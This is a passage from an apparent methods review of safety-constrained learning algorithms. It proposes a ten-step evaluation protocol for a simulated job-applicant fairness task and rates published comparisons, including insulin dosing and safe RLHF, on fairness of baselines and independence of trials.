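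Thomas and colleagues reply that many users of standard software can't be expected to work out an objective that prevents the harm. On this view, the missing limit is part of what the comparison is meant to measure.

Both sides have a point, because they are asking different questions.

| Constrained learner compared with | Question |
|---|---|
| A standard learner with no limit | What happens to users who run ordinary software and add nothing? |
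| A tuned penalty | Does a stated limit work better than careful tuning? |
| The same constrained search without a test | Does the safety test prevent further failures, and at what cost? |
| Group cut-offs on the most accurate model | Would a simpler method do as well, if the group is known? |

A standard learner with no limit is a fair baseline for the first question, but comparing against it gives no evidence that one constrained learner is better than another. The size of the gap is more informative than a count of the standard learner's failures, because the gap does not depend on the chosen tolerance. The objection applies less to the insulin comparison than to the others, because the standard learner's objective already penalised low blood sugar.

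### A protocol for the applicant task

All of these requirements are easy to apply to the invented applicants, since more data can be generated as needed and a linear model takes almost no time to train.

1. Before any training, publish the population, the tolerance (0.1), the permitted failure probability (0.05), the fallback, every measure of harm and the analysis.
2. Generate 1,000 fresh data sets at each of three sizes: 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 applicants. With no failures, 1,000 trials give an upper limit of 0.3%.
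3. Give every learner the same data sets and the same family of straight lines. All may use group membership in training, and none may use it for new applicants. Report methods that need it in a separate category.
4. Let each learner try up to 20 settings within each data set, using a selection rule fixed in advance. Record the computing time.
5. Run ordinary and constrained searches, each with and without the safety test, using the same search data and the same margin in both constrained versions. Add a tuned penalty, and an untested constrained search that uses all the records.
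6. Calculate each line's true gap and mean squared error from the known distributions, so that no sampling error enters the evaluation.
7. Count NSF as the fallback. Use the résumé score itself as the main fallback, and repeat the analysis with a less accurate one.
8. Report the failure rate with its upper limit, the solution rate, the average error over all runs, and the average and largest excess over the tolerance.
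9. Measure how often each line underrates someone by more than 2 points, separately for each group. Then raise group B's scores by 0.1 and measure the gap again.
10. Publish the code and the result of every run, including those that returned NSF.

Steps 3 to 5 would work on the student records with little change, but steps 2 and 6 would not, because nobody can draw new students from Brazil's population or calculate the true gap in that population.

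### How the published comparisons rate

The ratings below apply the same criteria to the main published comparisons. "Partly" covers a wide range, so each cell gives the main reason.

| Comparison | Equal information and tuning | Isolates the cause | Outcomes | Independent trials | Independent measure of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job applicants, Thomas and colleagues | Partly: penalties not tuned | Partly: no constrained search without a test | Partly: NSF not scored as a fallback | Yes: 200 fresh data sets per size | Partly: exact gap, but no shifted data |
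| Student grades, Thomas and colleagues | Partly: two penalty values | No: limit and test change together | Partly: no failure rate over fresh data | No: 43,303 nearly identical training sets | Partly: held-out students, same measure |
| Student classification, Thomas and colleagues | Partly: most rivals had a different limit | No: no version without the test | Partly: no fallback | Partly: 250 draws from one pool | Partly: held-out students, same measure |
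| Insulin dosing, Thomas and colleagues | Yes: same records, candidates and estimates | Yes, for the safety test | Yes: NSF scored as the old policy | Yes: 200 simulated trials | Partly: several measures, one simulator |
| Fairness methods, Cruz and Hardt | Yes: 50 settings each | Yes, for the underlying model | Partly: no failure rate | No: one split per data set | Partly: held-out data, same measure |
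| Image groups, Idrissi and colleagues | Yes: all methods tuned | Partly: no safety test | Partly: no failure rate | No: five runs | Partly: labelled groups only |
| Robot tasks, Tomilin and colleagues | Yes: all methods tuned | Partly: no safety test | Partly: average cost only | No: ten runs | No: same cost in training and evaluation |
| HC-RLHF and Safe RLHF, Chittepu and colleagues | Partly: same cost model, different limits | No: margin and test change together | Partly: no fallback | Partly: 30 resampled trials, HC-RLHF only | Partly: a second model as judge |
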